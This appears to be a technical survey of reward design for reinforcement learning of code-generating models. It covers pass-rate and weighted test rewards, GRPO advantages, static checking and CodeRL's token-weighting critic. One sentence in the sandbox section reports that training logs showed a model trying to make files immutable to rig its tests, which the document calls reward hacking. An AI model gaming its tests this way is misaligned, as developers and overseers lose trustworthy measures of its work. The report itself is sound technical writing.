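# Learned critics and test execution as rewards for code-generating models

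## How running a program becomes a training reward

A code-generating model is a language model that writes a computer program from a description of what the program should do. Its developers first train it to continue existing text and code. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, a computer runs them on tests, and a training algorithm makes programs like the ones that passed more likely. The test result is a direct signal, but it arrives only once the program is complete and is often just pass or fail. A learned critic is a neural network that predicts the result from the code, so it can score parts of a program that can't be run on their own. How much a critic can add depends on what the tests leave out.

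### From tokens to a test result

A language model produces text in tokens, units of a few characters each. At every step it takes the task description and everything written so far, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software samples one token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes this in the usual terms of reinforcement learning: the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes only at the end. The policy is the rule for choosing the next token, and training changes this rule. A prefix is the part of the program written so far, and a rollout is one complete attempt. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already framed program writing this way and trained a critic for it.

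A unit test is a small check with a known answer. For a sorting function, one test might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3, and another might supply an empty list. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write the arrangement formally. Each problem x has a finite set of tests, and running a program y on any one of them gives 0 or 1. The usual reward is then

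R(x, y) = 1 if y passes every test, and 0 otherwise.

The binary execution reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A program that passes 99 of 100 tests earns the same 0 as one that does not start, unless the developers give partial credit. A program that earns a 1 may still be wrong, because the tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

Code written by a model in training may loop forever, fill the memory or delete files, so developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, describes a sandbox for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bugs in real code repositories. Each task had its own Docker container with no network access and an optional memory cap. The model issued shell commands, edited files and ran code until it submitted, and then a verifier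 ran the test suite and returned 1 or 0. The logs contained attempts to make files immutable, which could break the environment or rig the tests (a form of reward hacking), so the sandbox also needed a command filter.

### The policy gradient

A test run returns a number and no derivative. Nothing in it indicates which way to move the model's parameters, so ordinary gradient descent on the test result is impossible. Policy gradient methods differentiate the probability of the program instead. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy writes program y for problem x. The quantity to maximise is the average reward J, which is the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all possible programs. Only π depends on the parameters, and the chain rule gives ∇π = π · ∇ log π. Therefore

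∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where E is an average over programs that the policy itself writes. A handful of sampled programs is enough to estimate it. The log-probability of a program is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each sampled program pushes all of its own tokens up, in proportion to its reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the full derivation. The estimator is an old one, known as REINFORCE.

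With rewards of 0 and 1, this raw form changes the model only after a success, and the estimate is noisy. Subtracting a baseline b helps:

∇J = E[ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ].

The baseline b may depend on the problem and the prefix, but not on the token being judged. Under that condition, it changes the noise in the update but not the average. This is because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero, so the terms containing b cancel in expectation. The difference R − b is the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than the baseline. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

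Algorithms differ mainly in where they get b. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, trains a value function for the purpose, a network that predicts the expected final reward from each prefix. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) raised two objections to this. The extra network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token has a reward. The replacement that the paper introduced, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same problem and takes the group's own average as the baseline. For attempt i with reward rᵢ,

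Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token of attempt i receives the same Aᵢ. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither affects how the reward is spread over the program.

### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the policy has a 5% chance of solving a certain problem and GRPO samples eight attempts.

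| Attempts that pass | Chance of this | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 8 | 66% | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 28% | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 5% | +1.73 | −0.58 |

If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. If one attempt passes, the mean is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is 0.331, which gives an advantage of +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which would make these about +2.47 and −0.35. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies rare successes. With four passes out of eight, the advantages would be only +1 and −1. Some variants skip this division. The leave-one-out method that Li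 and colleagues test alongside GRPO only subtracts the average of the other seven rewards, so a lone success gets +1 and each failure about −0.14.

One of the two issues in the example is that all the attempts have the same outcome. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is uniform (all pass or all fail) with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, so problems that are too easy waste as many attempts as problems that are too hard. Koyluoglu had an untrained model of 1.7 billion parameters attempt each problem in a pool of Python exercises eight times, and 68% of the problems gave uniform groups. In a pool of mathematics problems the figure was 51%. Steering training towards problems of medium difficulty cut the share of uniform groups on the code task from 63% to 23% and raised accuracy on held-out problems, after the same number of attempts, from 70.6% to 71.9%. This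 modest gain, measured over two runs per method, came from moving attempts to other problems. It doesn't create a gradient on a problem that the policy never solves. Larger groups help only slowly, since sixteen attempts at the 5% problem still all fail 44% of the time.

The other problem is that every token in a program gets the same value. In the group with one success, every token of the passing program gets +2.65, including those of a needless loop. Every token of a failing program gets −0.38, even if only one index is wrong. Working out which parts of a program caused its result is called credit assignment, and GRPO doesn't explicitly attempt it.

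Comparison within a group provides a little credit assignment. The eight advantages sum to zero, so if all eight programs open with the same line, the updates to that line cancel. They cancel exactly only if the programs are equally long, because GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt. After the programs diverge, each continuation usually appears only once in the group, so its good tokens can be separated from its bad ones only through repetition over many groups. Longer outputs make this harder because a single number has to cover more tokens. Zhang gives a range from about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics answer to more than 30,000 for a hard one, and cites a SWE-bench setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the whole-sequence update simple and scalable, but describes token-level credit as an open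 research problem. *VeriGate* (2026) cites both coarse credit and output length as reasons to score intermediate steps.

### Two senses of "dense"

Researchers call a reward "sparse" when it has either of two problems and "dense" when it solves either one, which causes a lot of confusion. A reward can be dense between attempts, meaning it gives different scores to programs with the same pass-or-fail result, or dense within a program, meaning it gives different scores to different positions in the code.

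*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "dense" to mean that rewards vary between attempts. It credits a program for each test it passes, so attempts in a group can receive different rewards even if none passes every test. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for rewards that vary within a program, and attaches a learned score to the end of each line. A reward can be dense in one sense without being dense in the other. For example, credit for individual tests may rank eight failed programs while giving every token within a program the same reward. Line scores may also vary within each program but add up to the same total for all eight.

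### What each kind of critic scores

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) separates rewards from tools, such as compilers and test suites, from rewards produced by learned evaluators. Tool-based rewards are deterministic and do not depend on any model, while learned rewards can drift as models change. "Critic" here means any network trained to predict whether code is correct, and three kinds recur.

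| Critic | What it scores | When a score is available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | A finished program, with one number | After the last token, with no test run |
| Process reward model | The prefix up to the end of a step, here usually a line | At the end of each line, while the program is still growing |
| Value function | The prefix at any token: the expected final reward if the current policy carries on | At every token, though training must keep refreshing it as the policy changes |

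A reward model can therefore make the reward denser only between attempts. The other two can make it denser within a program, and a value function is the clearest example. Appending a token has no random outcome, so the token's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. Suppose the value at the start of the 5% problem is 0.05. The policy writes a line that commits it to the right algorithm, and the value rises to 0.40. A later line has a wrong index, and the value falls to 0.10. The program then fails, and the value drops to 0. The credits are +0.35, −0.30 and −0.10, which sum to −0.05, the final reward minus the starting value. A plain baseline would give the attempt the same total, but the value function puts most of the blame on the line with the bug, and this works even if all eight attempts fail. It also requires the value function to be accurate, which is what *DeepSeekMath*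 doubted. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model of that name, reported scoring code with a compiler and predefined test cases and using no neural reward model for reasoning tasks.

The distinction between a value function and a process reward model is not sharp. If the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, the value of a prefix is the probability that the current policy will finish it correctly. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) interprets a process reward model's score in nearly the same way, as the probability of a correct final answer given the prefix. Other process reward models learn from labels that mark whether a step is sound in itself, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, and a line can be sound even if an earlier mistake has already made the program wrong. Dai and colleagues use a more generous standard, counting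 a prefix as good if at least one of 20 sampled completions passes all the tests. A prefix with a value of 0.05 would get that label about 64% of the time. The meaning of "outcome reward model" also varies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses it for any reward on the finished sequence, including a plain check of the final answer with no learned model.

Tests usually cannot score a prefix because half a program seldom runs. A function cut off in the middle of a loop may not parse, and if it does, it has no finished result to compare with the expected one. The policy can instead complete the prefix many times and have every completion tested, but this requires many extra programs for each line scored. A critic takes text as its input, so it can score code that is incomplete or even invalid. It trains on earlier prefixes paired with whether the finished programs passed,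 and learns which beginnings tend to lead to a pass. Its score is a prediction about completions in general and can be wrong about any particular one.

Some evidence suggests that such a forecast can be made from unfinished work. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) fitted a linear probe to a model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The probe predicted whether the first attempt would pass with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. (AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random pass above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5.) Because all attempts at a problem share the same activations at that point, the probe can tell easy problems from hard ones but cannot rank two attempts at the same problem. It could serve as a baseline, but it does not assign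 credit. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) probed models partway through repairs to real repositories. The probes predicted whether the current code passed its tests with an AUC of up to 0.83, and they predicted the results of edits up to about 25 steps ahead better than chance. Some of that signal may again reflect task difficulty, and some may come from test output that the agent had already seen.

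## What the tests can provide before a critic is trained

A test run shows which tests passed, whether the program crashed and which lines the computer executed, but a binary reward reduces all of this to a 0 or 1. A training algorithm can use the fuller record with little extra work, because the tests have to run anyway. To use a critic, developers must also collect labelled programs, train a second network and usually keep it in memory while the policy trains. So it makes sense to find out first how well the policy can learn from execution results alone.

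### Rewarding the share of tests passed

The simplest change is to replace the binary reward with the pass rate:

r(x, y) = (number of tests that y passes) / (number of tests for problem x).

When the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a program that passes 99 of 100 tests earns 0.99 instead of 0, and a group of failed attempts can still produce an update to the model.

Li and colleagues tested whether this helps by training three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and changing only the reward. The training set had 3,521 Python problems of the kind found in programming contests and coding interviews, and training used 16 attempts per problem and 768 updates. All three models were trained with GRPO, and one was also trained with the leave-one-out method. The table gives results on 403 held-out problems, in per cent. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt passes every test, and pass@16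 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, leave-one-out | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

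The pass-rate reward brought no lasting gain over the binary reward. Pass@1 was nearly the same in three comparisons and 2.2 points lower in the fourth, and pass@16 was about two points lower in all four. The pass rate sped up early training for the first model under GRPO, but the binary reward caught up. The early lead was much weaker with the leave-one-out method, plausibly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences between failed programs. By the end of training, the first model solved almost the same problems with either reward, with the same outcome on 97% of the training set.

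Two modified versions did no better. One gave more weight to harder tests, using difficulty labels that Li and colleagues had computed before training, and reached 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16 on the first model. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward after that. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, level with the binary reward alone.

The pass rate was dense enough, with at least three different values in 77.5% of the groups that had any variation in reward. So Li and colleagues looked at the direction of the updates. They took 392 problems on which none of the 16 attempts passed every test, and got a correct solution to each from a stronger model. They then applied one small update based on the 16 failed attempts and found that the probability of the correct solution hardly changed. When they added a reworded copy of the correct solution to the group, the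 probability rose clearly.

That comparison somewhat favours full passes, because the added copy resembles the solution whose probability was measured. It might also show no progress for a failed program that was partway to a different correct algorithm. Even so, the pass rate barely moved the policy on these problems, where it should help most because the binary reward gives no update.

The pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. One problem was to compute, for each cell of a matrix, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. A brute-force attempt that relied on dividing very large integers passed 84% of the tests before timing out. It received a high advantage, although fixing it would take a different algorithm. Another attempt took a more useful approach but contained a logical error. It passed fewer tests and received a lower advantage.

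To count such cases, Li and colleagues had a language model compare each failed program with the correct one. It separated near misses, which a small patch could fix, from programs whose approach was wrong or far too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), the highest-scoring program with a bad approach passed more tests than the best near miss. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, a bad approach received a positive advantage while a near miss received a negative one. Updates from the same group then push in opposite directions and largely cancel. The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge, and fell to between 21.5% and 26.6% when GPT-5.4 sorted the programs. The 36.5% figure varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4% across judges and prompts.

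### Correcting for the number of easy tests

Some of this misranking occurs because test suites often contain many tests that check much the same easy behaviour, and the pass rate counts every one of them. Suppose a problem has 20 tests, 18 easy and 2 hard. Program A passes only the 18 easy ones and scores 0.90. Program B passes both hard ones and 15 of the easy ones and scores 0.85. B has solved the difficult part, but A gets the higher reward.

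Test suites often consist mostly of easy tests. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRPO*, counted a test as easy if the untrained policy passed it more than 80% of the time. Easy tests made up over 90% of the suite for 58% of the problems in CodeContests, a collection of competition problems. Their method, also called VeRPO, replaces the pass rate with a weighted sum and recalculates the weights from each group of attempts.

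The calculation starts with ρⱼ, the share of attempts in the group that pass test j. Each test then gets a weight that falls as its pass rate rises:

wⱼ = exp(−2ρⱼ).

A test has a weight of 1 if no attempt passes it and 0.14 if every attempt does. If the easy tests in the example have a pass rate of 0.95 and the hard ones 0.20, their weights are 0.15 and 0.67, which is enough to put B ahead of A.

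With more easy tests it would not be enough. Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones, at the same two pass rates. A program that passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones scores about 13.5, while one that passes 50 easy and 5 hard tests scores only about 10.9. VeRPO therefore divides each weight by the number of tests that resemble it:

dⱼ = Σₖ exp(−(ρⱼ − ρₖ)² / 2σ²),  w′ⱼ = wⱼ / dⱼ.

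The sum is over all the tests for the problem. A test with nearly the same pass rate as test j adds about 1 to dⱼ, and a test with a very different pass rate adds almost nothing. The width σ is half the standard deviation of the pass rates. In the 20-test example, d is about 18 for the easy tests and 2 for the hard ones. The 18 easy tests are now worth 0.15 in total, and the two hard tests are worth 0.67.

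| Reward | A: 18 easy, 0 hard | B: 15 easy, 2 hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Difficulty weights only | 2.69 | 3.58 |
| Difficulty weights with density correction | 0.15 | 0.79 |

In the 110-test example, the correction also reverses the order, giving scores of about 0.14 and 0.41. It also changes the baseline, and therefore the advantages. Wang and colleagues describe a program that passes 90 of 100 easy tests and the only hard test. Its advantage rises from −0.21 under difficulty weights alone, where it is negative because the rest of the group scores well on the easy tests, to +0.53 with the correction.

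Finally, VeRPO adds a reward for passing every test. It computes one advantage from the weighted test score and another from the full-pass result, then adds them without dividing either by the standard deviation. The method also covers multi-turn training, in which the policy sees the test results and revises its program. Each turn gets its own weighted score, and the full-pass reward shrinks by 5% per turn to favour passing in fewer turns.

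Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 problems with an average of 104 tests each. With one turn per attempt, VeRPO beat GRPO with a binary reward by 1.26 points of pass@1, averaged over six benchmarks. With up to four turns, the average gain was 3.13 points, and on Codeforces competition problems it was 8.83. The share of groups with no variation in reward was 60–70% under the binary reward and stayed below 25% under VeRPO. The extra calculation took 0.10 seconds per training step, less than 0.02% of the total time, and used no GPU memory.

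The test weights account for only part of VeRPO's 8.83-point gain over ordinary GRPO on Codeforces. GRPO reached 31.6%, VeRPO without the weighted test score reached 34.7%, and the full method reached 40.4%. About three points therefore came from other changes, such as dropping the division by the standard deviation. The density correction accounts for most of the rest. VeRPO reached 35.8% with the raw pass rate in place of the weighted score, and 35.1% with difficulty weights but no density correction. This is consistent with the failure of Li and colleagues' difficulty-weighted reward, which had no such correction. They also trained with a single turn, where VeRPO's own advantage is small.

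*CodeLift* (2026) reports a similar pattern for patches to whole code repositories. Training on the raw pass rate collapsed early. CodeLift puts trivial tests into one group with zero weight and gives more weight to groups of tests that few distinct patches pass. On average, 75.1% of its rollout groups had non-zero advantages, compared with 47.9% for the binary reward. Both methods depend on correct tests, since a test with a wrong expected answer also has a low pass rate and can receive a large weight.

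VeRPO also argues against learned rewards, but the evidence is thin. Wang and colleagues compared it with only one reward model, AceCodeRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter network trained on pairs of better and worse programs. With one turn per attempt, VeRPO scored 2.18 points higher on average than the reward model, which was also about 0.9 points below the plain binary reward. With several turns, training on the reward model's scores collapsed after about 190 steps. AceCodeRM-7B stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the programs it had to score became less like those it had learned from. The comparison included no value function, no process reward model and no reward model that kept learning during the run.

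### Signals that need no passing test

If every attempt fails every test, VeRPO gives them all zero. Simple checks can still separate some of these programs. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.2 to a program that parses, 0.4 if it runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything, then adds up to 0.4 more depending on the pass rate. A crash and a wrong answer therefore earn different rewards. But programs that run, print something and fail every test all get 0.6, whether they are one character away from correct or solve a different problem.

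Debugging tasks allow finer distinctions if the training data records which faults each program contains. *PreciseCoder* (2026) gives partial credit for each repaired fault, so an attempt that fixes one of two faults gets a higher reward than one that fixes neither, even though both fail the tests. It also gives a higher reward for smaller edits, which separates attempts that all pass. With unit tests alone, 65% of its training groups of six attempts gave no gradient. With the new reward, 39% gave none, and in nearly all of those groups the six attempts had produced the same correct fix. When a model writes a program from scratch, there is no list of known faults to check the program against.

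Static checking analyses code without running it and is available for any program. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: whether the answer contained any code, whether the code parsed, how closely it resembled a reference solution, its score from the Python checker Pylint, and its pass rate. Pylint looks for problems such as undefined names, unreachable code and poor style. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start from a masked sequence and fill it in over many steps. Each cell below gives pass@1 in per cent before training, after training on the Pylint score and after training on the pass rate.

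| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 84.1 / 78.7 / 85.4 | 70.9 / 69.8 / 72.0 | 29.7 / 30.0 / 29.1 |
| Seed-Coder | 78.7 / 79.3 / 79.9 | 71.2 / 70.9 / 70.9 | 33.4 / 33.7 / 33.6 |
| DiffuCoder | 61.6 / 61.0 / 54.9 | 59.0 / 60.8 / 62.7 | 13.4 / 15.5 / 12.3 |
| Dream-Coder | 64.6 / 68.9 / 64.0 | 65.6 / 66.7 / 66.9 | 17.4 / 18.9 / 19.9 |

Ouyang and colleagues also used the original HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, which makes 20 pairs of model and benchmark. Training on static checking led to higher scores than training on the pass rate in 12 of them, lower scores in 7 and the same score in 1. For the two left-to-right models, training on the pass rate took about twice as long as training on static checking or the simplest rewards.

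These results are weaker than the count suggests, because each model had only one training run per reward and many of the differences are tiny. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 0.6 points. Static checking substantially lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score on HumanEval+, and its result on HumanEval got worse as the training problems got harder. It was also compared with the pass rate, which had not beaten the binary reward for Li and colleagues. A more basic limit is that the Pylint score doesn't depend on the task description, so a tidy program that solves the wrong problem can get full marks. Static checking can teach a model to avoid certain mistakes, but it can't replace a test of whether the program does what the task asks.

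### Which tokens deserve the credit

The rewards described so far mostly separate one attempt from another. Execution can also help a little in assigning credit within a program, because it shows which code ran. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that used this. If the tests never enter a branch, the code inside it can't have affected the result, so StepCoder leaves those tokens out of the policy update. In one of the paper's examples, a test input ran only 75% of a correct program.

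StepCoder also makes the reward less sparse by shortening the task. The policy first receives most of a correct solution and writes only the ending. As its success rate rises, the starting point moves back towards the beginning, until the policy writes the whole program. This needs a correct solution to every training problem, but no critic to judge partial ones. (StepCoder did use a value function, as part of ordinary PPO.)

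On the APPS+ benchmark, PPO alone solved 31.7% of problems. Masking unexecuted tokens raised this to 34.6%. The gradual lengthening alone gave 35.5%, and combining the two gave 36.1%, so the mask added 2.9 points to PPO alone but only 0.6 when combined with the other method. APPS+ has about three tests per problem, so much of the code may never run. A suite of 100 varied tests would probably leave less to mask. The mask also doesn't show which of the executed lines is faulty.

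Some systems give every token a reward without adding any information about where the fault is. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, trace syntax errors and linter warnings to the tokens responsible, which is real credit assignment for those faults. They can't do this for unit tests, so they spread the test result evenly over all the code tokens. If a program has n code tokens and a test reward of R, an even split gives each token

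rₜ = R / n.

This formula does not depend on what token t is. Suppose two failing programs of 100 tokens have the same R, but one has a wrong index at token 20 and the other a wrong comparison at token 80. Both receive the same 100 rewards. Policy gradient methods often credit a token with all the rewards from that point on, which here is R(n − t + 1)/n. Early tokens then get more than late ones, but only because of their position. Giving every token the full R would make the total grow with the length of the program, and Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues list length bias as an unsolved problem.

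Their 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, with 70% of the reward weight on the unit tests. They left a separate test of the token-level rewards to future work, so those rewards may have contributed little or nothing to the gain. The system also trains a value function, which could learn to tell good tokens from bad ones, but that information would come from a critic rather than from spreading the test result across the tokens.

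Execution can assign credit to parts of an output when each part can run separately. *Ockhamareto* (2026) trains a model to write unit tests and evaluates them on mutants, which are copies of a program with deliberate bugs. Each test gets credit for the mutants it is the first to catch, and that credit goes only to the test's own tokens. The lines of an ordinary program can't be scored this way because they depend on one another.

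### What is left for a critic

A critic is most clearly useful for scoring unfinished programs. A value function or process reward model can score a prefix, while every reward above needs a complete program, except syntax checks, which catch only errors of form.

A critic could also rank finished programs that fail every test. This would help in fewer groups than the binary reward suggests, because VeRPO left under a quarter of groups without a gradient, and in some of those every attempt had presumably passed. Ranking failures is also hard to learn from pass-or-fail labels. Every program in such a group has the same label, so the critic has to score each one by how much it resembles code that passed elsewhere. If it scores a polished program with the wrong algorithm above a clumsy one with a small bug, it will produce the same conflicting updates as the pass rate.

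## Training a critic to predict test results token by token

In 2022, Le and colleagues built CodeRL, which began the practice of weighting a program's tokens with a network trained on test results. They trained CodeT5, a code model with 770 million parameters, on problems that come with unit tests. They ran every program the model wrote against the tests, and a second, smaller network, the critic, set how strongly the result affected each token. The critic did not reduce the number of test runs, because it needed each program's result to set the weights.

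### Four outcomes and a greedy baseline

CodeRL sorts every program into one of four outcomes, each with a fixed return:

| Outcome | Return |
| --- | --- |
| Does not compile | −1.0 |
| Compiles but stops with a runtime error | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 |

The scale distinguishes a crash from a wrong answer, but it gives a program that fails one test out of twenty the same score as one that fails all twenty.

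Only a program that passes every test has a positive return, and the model almost never writes one for hard problems. Training on the raw returns would therefore make nearly everything the model writes less likely. To avoid this, CodeRL subtracts a baseline. For each problem, the model generates one program by random sampling and another by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The advantage is the sampled program's return minus the greedy program's return. A sampled program that fails a test has an advantage of +0.7 if the greedy program did not compile, and −1.3 if the greedy program passed every test.

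### How the critic weights each token

Le and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on correct solutions for up to ten epochs. They then froze it, used it to generate programs, ran them on the tests and trained the critic to predict the outcomes. In the last stage, they trained the policy again with the critic fixed.

The critic for CodeT5 was a small version of the same model. It takes in the problem description and the program, and computes a list of numbers hₜ, called a hidden state, at each token t. It works from left to right, so hₜ reflects only the description and the code up to that token. To judge the whole program, the critic merges these states by max-pooling, which means that for each entry in the list it keeps the largest value found anywhere in the program. An output layer turns the merged state into four probabilities, one per outcome:

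p(outcome | x, y) = softmax(W · maxpool(h₁, …, h_T) + b).

The training loss is the negative log of the probability that the critic assigns to the actual test outcome. Each program has a single label rather than one per token.

After this training, CodeRL applies the same output layer to each token's state separately, without the pooling:

qₜ = the probability of outcome u in softmax(W · hₜ + b),

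where u is the outcome of the actual test run. With y for the sampled program and y_b for the greedy one, the policy update is

∇J ≈ (r(y) − r(y_b)) · Σₜ qₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The value qₜ is the probability the critic assigns to the outcome that occurred, not the probability that the program is correct. If the program crashed, for example, qₜ is the critic's probability of a crash. The tests determine whether the program did better or worse than the baseline, and the critic only determines how strongly that result counts for each token.

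Suppose a four-token program fails a test, and the critic's probabilities of that outcome at the four tokens are 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The update for each token then depends on what the greedy program did:

| Token | Weight qₜ | Greedy program does not compile (+0.7) | Greedy program also fails a test (0) | Greedy program passes (−1.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.26 |
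| 2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0 | −1.04 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0 | −1.17 |

The critic makes the reward denser within a program but not between programs. Its weights lie between 0 and 1, so they can't change the sign of an update. If the program did worse than the baseline, CodeRL makes all its tokens less likely, including the good ones. If the program and the baseline have the same outcome, the advantage is zero, and the policy learns only from the supervised loss on correct solutions that CodeRL adds at every step.

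The column for +0.7 contains an oddity. Tokens 3 and 4 are where the critic is surest that the program will fail a test, and they get the strongest encouragement. This makes some sense, because failing a test is better than not compiling and those tokens may have helped the program to run at all. But they may also contain the bug. (Multiplying by a weight also changes the average update, which subtracting a proper baseline does not.)

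### What the critic added on APPS

Le and colleagues evaluated CodeRL on APPS, a set of 10,000 problems from coding websites, half of them reserved for testing. The table shows their pass@1 results for CodeT5 and the matching number of solved problems out of 5,000.

| Training after the first supervised stage | Pass@1 (%) | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.00 | 100 |
| More supervised training only | 1.50 | 75 |
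| Reinforcement learning only, with critic and baseline | 1.64 | 82 |
| Both, with the same weight on every token | 1.62 | 81 |
| Both, with weights that fall linearly from first token to last | 1.64 | 82 |
| Both, with critic but no baseline | 1.36 | 68 |
| Both, with critic and baseline | 2.20 | 110 |

CodeT5's pass@1 rose from 2.00% before this stage to 2.20% with the critic, a net gain of ten problems out of 5,000. Without the critic it fell to 1.62%, so most of the critic's gain made up for damage done by the rest of the procedure. More supervised training made the model worse, probably through overfitting, and so did reinforcement learning on its own. The whole improvement came from interview-level problems, where the number solved rose from 31 to 45, while the number of introductory problems solved fell from 66 to 62.

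A gain of ten problems could easily be luck, and the results have no error bars. A second model, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, improved from 1.12% to 1.44%, which makes luck alone less likely. But that comparison tests the full procedure, so it doesn't isolate the critic's contribution. For CodeT5, the baseline mattered at least as much as the critic, since removing the baseline lowered the score by 0.84 points and removing the critic lowered it by 0.58.

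Differences in set-up can change results far more than any of these effects. *Dr. Boot* (van der Vleuten, 2023), a master's thesis, fine-tuned the same CodeT5 model on APPS and measured a pass@1 of 0.22%, compared with 2.00% in the table. Van der Vleuten lists as possible reasons the use of only one reference solution per problem, a higher sampling temperature, 10 samples per problem instead of 1,000, and a poorly chosen learning rate. CodeRL's headline result of 2.69% is also not comparable with the table, which uses beam search, a decoding method that keeps the most probable partial programs. The full CodeRL system can also use a critic during generation, which is called critic sampling.

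### Whether the weights find the fault

Le and colleagues argue that equal weights penalize the correct parts of a program along with the faulty ones, and that the critic corrects this. Their results don't show that it does. The linear weights did no better than equal ones, so the critic must have supplied something more useful than position. But the gain might come from how the critic weights whole programs relative to one another, not from how it weights tokens within a program. If the critic gives a low probability to a program's actual outcome, all of that program's weights are low, so the program counts for less in training. The critic could then help by reducing the influence of unusual results, without locating any bugs. One could test this by giving every token the average weight of its program and seeing whether the gain disappears, but none of the variants in the table does this.

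Le and colleagues report that a critic built on GPT-2 small predicted which of four outcomes each of the policy's programs would have, with over 75% accuracy for whole programs. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each outcome was. The critic might recognise syntax errors and crashes well but still be unable to tell a correct program from one that fails a test. Some of its training labels were probably wrong too. CodeRL labelled every reference solution as passing, but van der Vleuten found that the first reference solution passed the hidden tests for only 93.28% of the training problems.

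Max-pooling causes a more basic problem, because critics can make the same prediction for every program but different predictions for individual tokens. A simplified critic might have two numbers per hidden state and two outcomes, pass and fail. Its output layer adds the two numbers, subtracts 4 and converts the result to a probability of failure with the logistic function. The table shows two ways the critic might represent the same two-token program.

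| Representation | State at token 1 | State at token 2 | Pooled state | Failure probability, whole program | Token 1 alone | Token 2 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| B | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The pooled states are identical, so the training loss is too. Under A neither token looks faulty, while under B the first token gets nearly all the weight. Training on whole programs does not favor the version that matches the real bug. The critic may still learn useful token states, since a feature that signals a bug has to arise somewhere in the program, but the loss does not require it to.

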